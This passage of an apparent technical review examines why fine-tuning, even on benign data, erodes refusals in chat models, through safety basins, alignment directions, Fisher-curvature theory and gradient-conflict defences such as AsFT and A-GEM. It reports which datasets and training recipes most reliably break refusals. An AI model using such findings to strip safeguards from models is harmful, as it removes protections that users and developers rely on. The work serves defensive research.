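Removing the system prompt lowered the score of every model that had one, by 53 points for the older Mistral. Llama-2's prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, helped several models but lowered the scores of the newer Mistral and the older Vicuna, although Peng and colleagues write that it improves safety universally. Without a system prompt, one of the Vicuna models became safer when the researchers added a little noise to its weights, so the original weights are not always at the safest point of the basin.

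### Why random noise does so little

Fine-tuning breaks refusals with much smaller weight changes than the noise a model can tolerate. Chen and colleagues measured both in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They treat the basin, the region within which the model tolerates noise, as extending to a standard deviation of 0.003 per weight. Over about 7 billion weights, such noise has a total length of $0.003 \times \sqrt{7 \times 10^9} \approx 251$.

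| Change to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Distance |
|---|---|
| Random noise at the edge of the basin | 251 |
| To an official fine-tuned version, Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152 |
| To the base model | 26 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful AdvBench data | 0.07 |

Chen and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning stays inside the basin, which they take as support for the view that benign fine-tuning there preserves a model's abilities. But judged by distance alone, the basin also contains the base model, which lacks the chat model's safety training, and the model trained on harmful data, which moved the least of all. So we can't tell from a distance of 26 or 0.07 whether a model still refuses.

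The difference is that random noise $\varepsilon$ spreads its change over every weight in no consistent pattern. Its component along any fixed direction $u$ of length 1 is $\langle \varepsilon, u\rangle$, which has a standard deviation of only 0.003, even though the noise as a whole has length 251. Training on AdvBench moves the weights 0.07 in a single direction, more than 20 times as far as the noise typically moves them along that direction. If refusals depend on a small share of directions, noise hardly disturbs them, while training can move the weights along one of those directions with a much smaller overall change. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* likewise notes that the loss of trained networks usually curves steeply in a few directions and is nearly flat in most.

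Chen and colleagues searched for the weight change of a given length that did the most damage. Safety, mathematics, coding and general knowledge all collapsed in that direction at the smallest step they plotted. They then moved Qwen along the directions that real fine-tuning had taken. The basin looked much the same towards the official fine-tuned version as it did in random directions, but it was narrower and steeper-sided towards the Alpaca model. Refusals collapsed quickly towards the AdvBench model, while the other abilities remained intact.

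### A narrow basin

Yang and colleagues describe the basin as wide in one direction and narrow in others. They define the alignment direction as the aligned chat model's weights minus its base model's weights. They obtained harmful directions by fine-tuning on small sets of harmful data, then measured how far a model could move along each before it failed a safety threshold.

| Model | Tolerance along alignment direction | Tolerance along harmful direction | Ratio |
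|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

This is good evidence that tolerance depends on direction. Yang and colleagues' explanation is less convincing. They found that harmful directions are almost orthogonal to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006, and conclude that orthogonal movement endangers safety. But random directions are also almost orthogonal to it, with a cosine of 0.0085, and models tolerate those well. In a space with billions of dimensions, nearly every direction is almost orthogonal to the alignment direction, and only a few of them can be especially harmful.

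Their defence, AsFT, penalises the part of the weight change $\Delta W$ that lies outside the alignment direction:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert C^{\perp} \Delta W\rVert^2,$$

where $C^{\perp}$ removes the component along the alignment direction. On the news task with a tenth of the data harmful, AsFT cut Llama-2's rate of unsafe answers from 17.6% to 4.0% with no loss of accuracy. With no harmful examples in the data, the rates were 2.4% without AsFT and 1.6% with it, so this experiment offers little evidence about benign data.

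When Yang and colleagues penalised movement along the alignment direction instead, the rate of unsafe answers stayed high. They take this to confirm the narrow basin, but the two penalties differ in more than direction. If nearly all of a training update lies outside the alignment direction, penalising movement outside it restrains almost the whole update, while penalising movement along it restrains very little. Testing a penalty on total distance, regardless of direction, would show how much the alignment direction contributes. Yang and colleagues' method did outperform Lisa, a defence that also limits drift, but Lisa changes the training in other ways as well.

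Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested more directly whether the change from base to aligned model identifies something specific to safety. They split that change into components and used the strongest ones to define a subspace, a small set of directions and their combinations. They then kept only the part of each update from fine-tuning on mathematics and on harmful answers that lay inside the subspace, and compared the results with those from random subspaces.

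The subspace captured the same share of the harmful update as of the useful one. The part of the useful update inside the subspace improved mathematics more than an equally large random part did, and the corresponding part of the harmful update likewise increased harmfulness more than a random part. When Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned on a mixture of useful and harmful data and removed the part of the update inside the subspace, harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. They found no separate safety subspace in any of five Llama and Qwen models.

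These results are compatible with the tolerances that Yang and colleagues measured, because a model may tolerate a long step exactly along the line from base to aligned weights and still become harmful through other combinations of the same components. But the results cast doubt on whether the alignment direction can separate safe updates from dangerous ones. Ponkshe and colleagues suggest that its components are mostly directions in which any training has a large effect.

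### A guarantee for any fine-tuning data

Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage that holds for all data, harmful or benign. It applies to a model that adds fresh random noise to its weights before answering. Let $p$ be the share of harmful prompts that the noisy model handles safely before fine-tuning, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, and $D$ the distance the weights move. After fine-tuning, the share is at least

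$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{D}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AdvBench, the researchers use $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.003$. If fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.001, the model is certain to handle at least 83% of the prompts safely. At 0.003 the guaranteed share is 61%, and at 0.01 it is 2%.

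Chen and colleagues give 0.01 as the size of the guaranteed region, and none of their fine-tuning runs stayed within it. Even the shortest run, on AdvBench, moved the weights seven times that distance. For the longer Alpaca run, a guarantee of just 50% would require a noise level $\sigma$ about 800 times as large, and the noisy model would still have to be safe on 90% of prompts. The bound is loose because it has to hold for the worst direction the weights could move, which ordinary training seldom follows.

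The formula suggests that models with wider basins should forget less. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with noise added to its weights at every step. Later fine-tuning on Alpaca raised its loss on the original web text from 2.97 to 3.37, while a normally trained model's loss rose from 2.94 to 3.49.

They conclude that tolerance to noise translates directly into less forgetting, but their comparison of training methods contains an exception. A model trained with mild dropout, which adds noise to the activations, tolerated noise in its weights better than the normal model (a loss of 4.97 against 7.41 at the highest noise level). But the dropout model forgot more (11.79 against 7.64) after fine-tuning on mathematics had moved both models the same distance. These figures all measure text prediction, so they don't show what would happen to refusals.

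### Choosing which slice to look at

A plot of the basin shows one line or plane through a space of billions of dimensions. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, show that the curvature of a random slice reflects, on average, the mean curvature over all directions. If slightly more directions curve upwards than downwards, a random slice will often look like the bottom of a bowl, even when hundreds of directions lead down and out of it.

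Testing more random directions doesn't solve this. Chen and colleagues estimate with 99% confidence that over 90% of directions leave Qwen's safety unchanged, although their paper is inconsistent about the noise level. The remaining directions could still include every one that fine-tuning follows. Li and colleagues had already found that training paths lie in a space of very few dimensions, which random directions almost entirely miss. For this reason, Peng and colleagues plotted fine-tuning along the line from the original weights to the final ones. On those plots, training on 100 harmful examples moves Llama-2 out of the basin, while training on the same examples mixed with 100 safe ones keeps it inside. But the plots can be drawn only after fine-tuning is finished, and "inside the basin" means only that the model still refuses, so it can't explain why the safe examples helped.

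*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* criticises basin studies for measuring the size of a change but not its direction. A VISAGE score has the same limitation when used to forecast. It is the same for every dataset, so it can't explain why Alpaca weakens a model's refusals when school arithmetic mostly doesn't.

Measuring safety as the weights move along a direction computed from the fine-tuning data could distinguish between datasets. Chen and colleagues tried this with two sets of programming examples, one of secure code and one of code with hidden security flaws. They computed a gradient direction from each set and moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct along it. General knowledge was equally stable in both directions, but the safety basin was much narrower in the insecure-code direction.

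This comes closer to a prediction for a particular dataset, because it uses the original model and the data and could be done before training. It hasn't been properly tested yet. Chen and colleagues compared only two datasets, and in *From Data to Behavior*, fine-tuning a different Qwen model on secure code did slightly more damage than fine-tuning on insecure code. Like any score computed only from the starting weights, this one would also miss damage that begins after the gradients have changed.

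## Can training that starts in a safe direction turn towards damage?

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, by Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), argues that fine-tuning can begin at right angles to every direction that matters for refusals and still curve towards them, because the gradient changes as the weights move. Springer and colleagues offer a theorem about how fast this happens and a score meant to identify the datasets that cause it.

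### Why a random update should do little harm

The theory measures safety loss by how much a model's answers to harmful requests change. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights after safety training and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to request $x$. The Fisher information matrix is

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[s\,s^\top\big], \qquad s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta}(y \mid x)\big|_{\theta = \theta^*},$$

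where the requests $x$ are harmful ones and the answers $y$ come from the model itself. For a direction $v$ of length 1, $v^\top F v$ is the average of $\langle s, v\rangle^2$. It is large when a small step along $v$ strongly changes the probabilities of the model's answers.

If the weights move by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new answers, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is about

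$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta.$$

There is no linear term because the divergence is zero at the start and can't be negative. Suppose a model has two weights, and $F$ has curvature 0 along the first and 8 along the second. Moving the first weight by 10 adds nothing to the quadratic term, while moving the second by 0.1 adds ½ × 8 × 0.01 = 0.04.

Springer and colleagues use this divergence as the safety loss, and so assume that the safety-trained model already gives ideal answers. Any change then counts as damage, even if the model only words its refusals differently or refuses more firmly.

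Benign data often erode safety, even though fine-tuning would be almost harmless if its updates were random. Springer and colleagues set out the random-update argument in order to reject it. In a model with $n$ weights, a random update of length $\eta$ has an expected safety loss of $\eta^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)/2n$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(F)$ adds up the curvature over all directions. If 100 directions out of 3 billion matter for refusals, a random step of length 1 moves the weights only about 0.00018 within them.

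### Few weights or few directions?

The reassuring argument holds only if safety depends on few directions, and the best-known evidence for something like this comes from deleting weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each weight in Llama-2-7b-Chat mattered for refusals and for ordinary instructions, then set to zero those that mattered only for refusals. Removing under 3% of the weights pushed the ASR close to 100%, while average accuracy on six ordinary benchmarks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model.

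Guessing would score about 38% on those benchmarks, so a drop to 50% would be a substantial loss. The result was clearer when Wei and colleagues removed a few components of each weight matrix instead of single weights. The ASR reached 71% and accuracy stayed at 58%. But when they deleted the weights most important for refusals without sparing those that also served ordinary tasks, accuracy fell to about 35%, because much of what a model needs for refusing is also needed for ordinary tasks.

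Springer and colleagues cite the pruning result against the random-update argument because deleting a random 3% of the weights does little. But the argument predicts this small effect, and the argument fails only because training updates aren't random.

Wei and colleagues also tried freezing the safety-critical weights during fine-tuning on Alpaca. The table shows the resulting ASR.

| Share of all weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
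|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped preserve safety when fine-tuning used ten examples, but hardly helped with a hundred. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. The result also shows why a change can involve few directions but many weights. A single direction can combine tiny changes to billions of weights, so freezing even two thirds of them leaves many ways to move along it.

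*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the gradients of different refusal examples lie in a low-dimensional subspace. A single refusal example gave nearly the same update direction as a whole batch. This supports the idea that refusals are sensitive to a few combinations of weights, although it doesn't show that those combinations affect only refusals.

### How a straight start can bend

The two-weight model is enough to show the proposed mechanism. Call the first weight $a$ and the second, sensitive weight $b$, and suppose that near the starting point (0, 0) the fine-tuning loss is

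$$L(a,b) = -a - 0.2\,ab.$$

The gradient at the start is (−1, 0), so the first step increases $a$ and leaves $b$ alone. But the slope of the loss along $b$ is $-0.2a$, so once $a$ has increased, training starts to increase $b$ too. Let the training time $t$ be the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Early in training, $a$ is about $t$ and $b$ is about $0.1t^2$, so the safety loss is about ½ × 8 × $(0.1t^2)^2 = 0.04t^4$. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies $b$ by 4 and the safety loss by 16, for example from 0.04 at $t = 1$ to 0.64 at $t = 2$.

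The general derivation uses gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weights move with velocity $-g(\theta)$, where $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. Their acceleration is the rate at which this velocity changes along the path, which works out as $Hg$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. With both measured at the starting weights, the path is

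$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + O(t^3).$$

If $g$ has no component in the sensitive directions, the term in $t$ contributes nothing there, and the displacement in those directions grows with $t^2$. Safety loss is quadratic in the displacement, so it grows with $t^4$. If $g$ does overlap with the sensitive directions, the displacement grows with $t$ and the safety loss with $t^2$, so damage starts at once, even without curvature.

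Springer and colleagues call their set of assumptions the Alignment Instability Condition. Let $P$ be the projection onto the $d$ most sensitive directions. The condition requires:

- Low-rank sensitivity: the curvature of $F$ is at least $\lambda$ in each of these $d$ directions, and adds up to at most $\varepsilon$ over all the others.
- Initial orthogonality: $\lVert Pg\rVert \le \varepsilon$, so the first step hardly touches the sensitive directions.
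- Curvature coupling: $\lVert F^{1/2}P\,Hg\rVert \ge \gamma$, so the acceleration points partly into them. The factor $F^{1/2}$ weights each direction by the square root of its curvature.

In the two-weight model $\varepsilon$ is 0 and $\gamma$ is $\sqrt8 \times 0.2$, or about 0.57.

### What the bound guarantees

Under these assumptions, the displacement in the sensitive directions, weighted by curvature, satisfies

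$$\lVert F^{1/2}P(\theta(t)-\theta^*)\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \varepsilon t - O(t^3).$$

The safety loss is half the square of this displacement. The table uses invented values, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and leaves out the $O(t^3)$ term.

| Training time $t$ | Lower bound on displacement | Guaranteed safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0005 | none |
| 0.2 | 0 | none |
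| 1 | 0.04 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.0162 |

A length can't be negative, so the bound is uninformative until $t$ exceeds $2\varepsilon/\gamma$, which is 0.2 here. A thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 give only $t = 0.1$. The more careful version in the paper's appendix multiplies $\varepsilon$ by the square root of the largest curvature. If that curvature is 25, that version is uninformative until $t = 1$.

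The final formula in the main text wrongly makes the safety loss at least proportional to $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$, while the proof in the appendix ends with $\gamma^2t^4$. The appendix is right, because $\gamma$ already includes the curvature through $F^{1/2}$. In the two-weight model, $\gamma^2$ is 0.32, and $\gamma^2t^4/8$ gives exactly the $0.04t^4$ found above. Doubling the curvature from 8 to 16 would double both $\gamma^2$ and the safety loss, but it would quadruple $\lambda\gamma^2$. The extra $\lambda$ exaggerates the effect of sharp curvature but doesn't change the fourth power of time.

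A gap in the proof is more serious. The quadratic formula for safety loss is an approximation whose error can grow as the cube of the distance moved, and that distance grows in proportion to $t$. The proof therefore shows only that the loss is at least a multiple of $t^4$ minus a multiple of $t^3$. When $t$ is small, $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$ (a hundred times larger at $t = 0.01$), so the fourth-power law doesn't follow. It would follow if the quadratic formula were exact, as it is in the two-weight model. For real networks, the law is better read as a plausible approximation than as a proved result.

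The sensitive directions can also rotate as the weights change. The appendix accounts for this with a constant $\rho$, which reduces the leading term to $(\gamma/2 - \rho)t^2$. The coupling $\gamma$ must therefore exceed $2\rho$ for the bound to guarantee anything, although the paper's stated condition is only that $\gamma$ exceed $\rho$. Springer and colleagues do not estimate $\gamma$ or $\rho$.

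### Evidence for the first two assumptions

Springer and colleagues tested low-rank sensitivity by computing gradients on 100 safe answers from the BeaverTails dataset. For each weight matrix, they compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers by random projection and calculated the eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrix, which give its curvature along its main directions. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, and the pattern was similar in every layer.

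Some of this pattern was unavoidable, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. At least 3,996 of the 4,096 would be zero in any model. Only the decline within the first hundred is informative, and interpreting it requires a comparison with another skill. Guo and colleagues compared refusals with science questions, again using 100 inputs for each. The largest eigenvalues held 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science questions. Sensitivity is therefore more concentrated for refusals, but considerable concentration seems to be normal. They also found that extra safety training reduced the largest eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers, so the value of $\lambda$ depends heavily on how a developer trained the model.

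Both teams used answers from a dataset, but the definition calls for answers sampled from the model. This substitute is known as the empirical Fisher, and *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) describes it as considerably less useful for measuring curvature. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) also shows that it does not generally capture second-order information. For example, it can mislead here if the model gives the dataset's style of answer a low probability. All the gradients then share a component that makes this style more likely, and that component alone creates one large eigenvalue.

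Springer and colleagues did not measure initial orthogonality, and other results give reasons to doubt it. Yi and colleagues found a cosine of 0.02 between benign and safety gradients, which is small but far larger than chance would produce, since two random directions in a space of ten million dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0003. *NeuronGuard* (2026) also reports that task and safety gradients conflicted in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps, although a count of conflicts doesn't measure how strong they were.

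Safety is also entangled with other skills, which is a further problem for this assumption. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different weight updates in aligned models and found the most overlap between training on mathematics and training on harmful answers. They expected the most overlap to be between harmful training and the original alignment update, if those two shared a set of safety directions. This evidence is indirect, because they compared weight updates rather than directions of the Fisher matrix. But if refusals and ordinary skills are sensitive to the same directions, an ordinary gradient will probably overlap with those directions from the first step. Safety loss would then initially grow as $t^2$, and curvature would only add to it.

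### The overlap score

Springer and colleagues also turned the quadratic formula into a score for a fine-tuning run. For each weight matrix, they took the change $\Delta W$, flattened it into a vector, applied the same random projection $R$ as before, and computed

$$\text{OS} = \big(R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)\big)^\top F\,\big(R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)\big).$$

They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA. Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded the models' answers to the 520 AdvBench prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives the average grades.

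| Dataset | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Samsum | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, top 100 by gradient matching | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
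| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When the researchers trained all the weights, the two bad-advice datasets had overlap scores similar to the openly harmful one, while Samsum, random Alpaca and GSM8K scored much lower. The scores of the selected Alpaca examples did not stand out from the harmless group, even though these examples did nearly as much damage as the bad advice. Springer and colleagues suggest that random projection added noise, or that Alpaca is too varied.

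This exception weakens the result considerably. The datasets of risky financial advice and wrong medical advice contain harmful answers, which a good content filter might flag. Only four of the seven datasets are benign, and the Alpaca selection was the most important one for the score to identify. GSM8K presents a similar problem because it is in the low-scoring group, but its harm grade in Qwen, 3.42, is much closer to that of risky financial advice than to Samsum's. The score seems to separate harmful content from harmless content better than it separates damaging benign data from the rest.

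The score is also the same whether training moves the weights by $\Delta W$ or by $-\Delta W$, so training that strengthened refusals could score as high as training that removed them. Two-sided gradient matching has other faults, but it does distinguish these two cases.

With LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relation to harm. Springer and colleagues offer two explanations. The first draws on *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), which found that LoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, adds "intruder dimensions" to the weight matrices. These are strong new components that don't resemble any in the original matrix, and they could make a Fisher matrix computed from the original model a poor guide to the new one. The second is that LoRA strengthens curvature coupling, which the overlap score leaves out. This can't be right as it stands, because coupling affects the path the weights take, and $\Delta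 W$ is measured at the end of that path, so it already includes any bend. If the score fails on the finished weight change, the likelier causes are a poor estimate of $F$ or a change too large for the quadratic formula.

Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk before fine-tuning, using only the dataset and a precomputed Fisher matrix. But the version they ran requires $\Delta W$, which exists only after fine-tuning, when a developer could simply test the model on harmful prompts instead.

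### Is the damage inevitable?

The paper describes the loss of safety under its assumptions as "structurally inevitable" and as an intrinsic property of gradient descent. Even without the gap in the proof, the theorem would cover only models that meet all three conditions, and only for a short stretch of training. Some of the paper's own runs showed no damage. Llama's harm grade was 1.11 before LoRA training and 1.10 after training on either Samsum or GSM8K. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), who include some of the original team, are more careful in a later abstract, which an online index lists under the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*. They call the three properties sufficient for degradation and write that curvature "can" cause the drift.

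The timing of damage in real runs doesn't clearly match the theory either. A fourth-power law predicts that damage starts slowly and grows faster as movement into the sensitive directions speeds up. But in the Samsum runs of Qi, Panda and colleagues, nearly all the damage happened in the first ten steps. This result doesn't support the theory, but it doesn't refute it, because they didn't measure movement along the directions of a Fisher matrix. A proper test would track the weights along those directions throughout training, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* does for its own danger directions.

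Springer and colleagues also go too far in concluding that keeping updates out of the sensitive subspace protects a model only temporarily, because curvature bends the path back into it. That is true of a check made once, at the start. A defence that removes the sensitive component from every step prevents the weights from ever moving in those directions, however strong the curvature. In the two-weight model, $b$ would stay at 0 for the whole run. Such a defence could still fail if the sensitive directions rotated or had been identified wrongly, but the theorem about curvature doesn't show that it must fail.

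### Measuring the bend before training

The theory's distinctive claims all depend on curvature coupling, which Springer and colleagues did not measure because they considered it to require too much computation. Without a measurement, the reassuring argument can be made again about the acceleration $Hg$. If $Hg$ pointed in a random direction, almost none of it would lie along the few directions that matter for refusals.

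There is some reason to expect that training that starts in a safe direction can turn towards damage. Multiplying the gradient by $H$ stretches it along the directions in which the fine-tuning loss curves most steeply. If refusals are sensitive to the same directions, as the entanglement found by Ponkshe and colleagues might suggest, the training path would bend towards them. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related pattern in problems where the loss is steep in a few directions and nearly flat in the rest. The gradient first turns away from the steep directions, then turns towards them and stays closely aligned with them. However, the paper analyses the training loss, not the effect on a second skill such as refusing.

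Coupling may also be much easier to estimate than Springer and colleagues assume. For a small number $\delta$,

$$Hg \approx \frac{g(\theta^* + \delta g) - g(\theta^*)}{\delta},$$

so the acceleration takes only two gradients of the fine-tuning loss. If sensitivity really is low-rank, $\gamma^2$ is then roughly the average squared inner product between $Hg$ and the gradients of the model's own answers to harmful requests. With 100 such answers, that means 100 more gradients and 100 inner products. Rounding errors could be a problem in models that store their weights at low precision, and the estimate would still have no sign. But it would use only the starting model and the data, so researchers could compute it for a few dozen benign datasets and check whether it predicts damage that the first gradient misses.

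## Is gradient conflict necessary for safety to be lost?

Guo and colleagues trained a model on only the least suspicious examples, and its refusals still collapsed. The refusals should have stayed intact if a minority of examples with unusual gradients caused most of the erosion. The researchers conclude that ordinary fine-tuning is enough to break safety, because refusing depends on a narrow route through the model's last layers that small weight changes easily disturb.

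### Training on the lowest-ranked examples

Guo and colleagues ranked the examples in Alpaca in two ways. The first ranking used the cosine similarity between each answer's gradient and a reference gradient from the 100 openly harmful examples of Qi, Zeng and colleagues. The second used the self-influence score of Guan and colleagues, which depends on the size of the gradient and requires no harmful examples. From each ranking, they took the 100 lowest-ranked examples as a "low-conflict" set to compare with 100 random ones.

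They trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these sets: Meta's original and two that they had first given extra safety training, one with 256 examples and the other with about 10,000. Each run updated all the weights over five passes through the data, with a batch size of 20 and a learning rate of 0.00005. GPT-4o mini judged the models' answers to HEx-PHI, and the figures are averages over two seeds.

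| Starting model | Before | Random 100 | Least similar to harmful gradients | Lowest self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| Extra safety training, 256 examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| Extra safety training, 10,000 examples | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Guo and colleagues draw two conclusions from this, one better supported than the other. The first is that conflict affects how much safety a model loses. In all three models, the examples least similar to harmful ones did 9 to 29 points less damage than random examples. Separate runs on 100 Alpaca examples elsewhere in the paper came within 4 points of the random figures here, so the larger gaps are unlikely to be chance. Ranking examples by self-influence worked less well, since the lowest-ranked examples did more damage than random ones in the model with the most safety training.

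The other conclusion is that safety can collapse without gradient conflict, because even the mildest set left the attack success rate above 52%. This conclusion follows only if the low-ranked sets were free of conflict. The paper also states that the highest-ranked examples did comparable damage, but it gives no attack success rate for them.

### Conflict with harmful answers or with refusals?

Training on an example weakens a refusal when the example's gradient opposes the refusal's gradient, and neither ranking measures this. The first uses only harmful answers, and He and colleagues had already found that a ranking like this can leave very damaging examples at the bottom. Self-influence does not account for the gradient's direction, so an example with a small gradient may still weaken refusals.

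There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that refusals can fail without any conflict. Suppose the training steps are very small. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at time $t$ and $r_t$ the gradient of the loss on a refusal. Over a run of length $T$, the loss on the refusal changes by

$$\ell_{\text{refusal}}(T) - \ell_{\text{refusal}}(0) = -\int_0^T \langle g_t, r_t\rangle\, dt.$$

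According to the equation, the refusal can become less likely only if the inner product is negative for some part of the run. The equation is not exact, because real steps have a finite size and optimisers such as Adam don't follow the plain gradient. Still, it suggests that the result shows only that an example's similarity to harmful answers at the start of training poorly predicts whether it will conflict with refusals over the next 25 steps. This makes risk scores based on that similarity less reliable, but it doesn't show that the damage happens without conflict. Recording the inner product with a set of refusals at every step would show whether the conflict was there from the start or developed as the weights changed.

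*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence, although its experiment had a different purpose. It compared ordinary fine-tuning with A-GEM, a version of Gradient Episodic Memory that needs less computation. A-GEM stores some safety examples and removes from each training step any part that conflicts with their average gradient. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench after training on Dolly. The "tuned" column shows the best result from adjusting settings such as the learning rate.

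| Model | Ordinary | Tuned | A-GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 16.0% | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.5% | 13.3% | 2.5% |
| Phi-3 (3B) | 49.0% | 18.3% | 4.6% |

Kim and colleagues prevented nearly all the damage to safety by removing the part of each training step that conflicted with refusals, which suggests that conflict contributes to the damage. But Llama-2's score on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions, fell from 4.46 to 3.81 out of 10, and the model complied with fewer harmless requests. The study also had no control that removed an equally large random part of each step, so some of the benefit may come from the model learning less.

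### The gap between 3.8% and 52%

Fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues ranked lowest with their two-sided score left the attack success rate at only 3.8%. Guo and colleagues used the same training recipe, so the recipe can't explain why their result was so different.

| | He and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
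| Weights trained | All | All |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Passes and batch size | 5, batches of 20 | 5, batches of 20 |
| Score | Similarity to harmful answers minus similarity to safe ones | Similarity to harmful answers |
| Test prompts | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
| Judge | GPT-3.5, worst grade only | GPT-4o mini |
| Random 100 | 13.0% | 76.2% |
| Lowest 100 | 3.8% | 52.7% |

The bottom row's 52.7% is close to a result from He and colleagues, but the match is probably a coincidence. Their own lowest-ranked examples gave 53.1% when they left out the safe answers, which makes the definition of the score the most obvious explanation for the row. But in their experiment the one-sided bottom set did four times as much damage as random data, while in the newer one it did less damage than random data. Changing the score can't account for that difference, since random examples have no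 score.

The rest must come from the model, the prompts or the judge. The model accounts for a little of it, since random Alpaca examples did twice as much damage to Llama-3-8B as to Llama-2 when He and colleagues tried both. Their strict judge probably lowered the figures too. The prompts can matter even more. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3.1 had an attack success rate of 6% on HEx-PHI and 55% on StrongReject, another set of harmful prompts that Guo and colleagues used as a check.

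Nobody has tried the two-sided score on Llama-3.1 with this recipe and these prompts. If its lowest-ranked examples also gave 50%, the claim that low-conflict data break safety would be much stronger. There is already some evidence against that claim, since fine-tuning this model on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that Li and colleagues' single-layer score ranked safest left its refusals intact, at least under their training settings.

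### Drift and the training recipe

Guo and colleagues attribute the collapse to "generic drift", the movement of the weights that any fine-tuning causes. They don't measure this drift separately from its direction. Their recipe is also harsh. The original Llama-3.1's accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 Alpaca examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. Guessing scores 25%, so the model lost almost a third of its advantage over guessing in the first 100 examples.

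With LoRA, the same number of examples left MMLU accuracy at 68.2% and lowered the attack success rate from 6.2% to 2.4%. Guo and colleagues don't report whether the LoRA model learned Alpaca's style as well as the fully trained one, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. With 5,000 examples, the LoRA model's attack success rate reached 44.8% while its MMLU accuracy was still 65.3%, so refusals can fail without a broad loss of ability. In other LoRA experiments, Cao and colleagues found that Alpaca weakened refusals in every run, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that two 8-billion-parameter models ended about as harmful as they began.

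The training recipe Guo and colleagues used also falls in a range known to be dangerous. When Guan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on selected Dolly examples, harm peaked with 50 to 100 examples and batches of 10 to 20. Harm also rose with the learning rate and levelled off above 0.00005, the rate Guo and colleagues chose.

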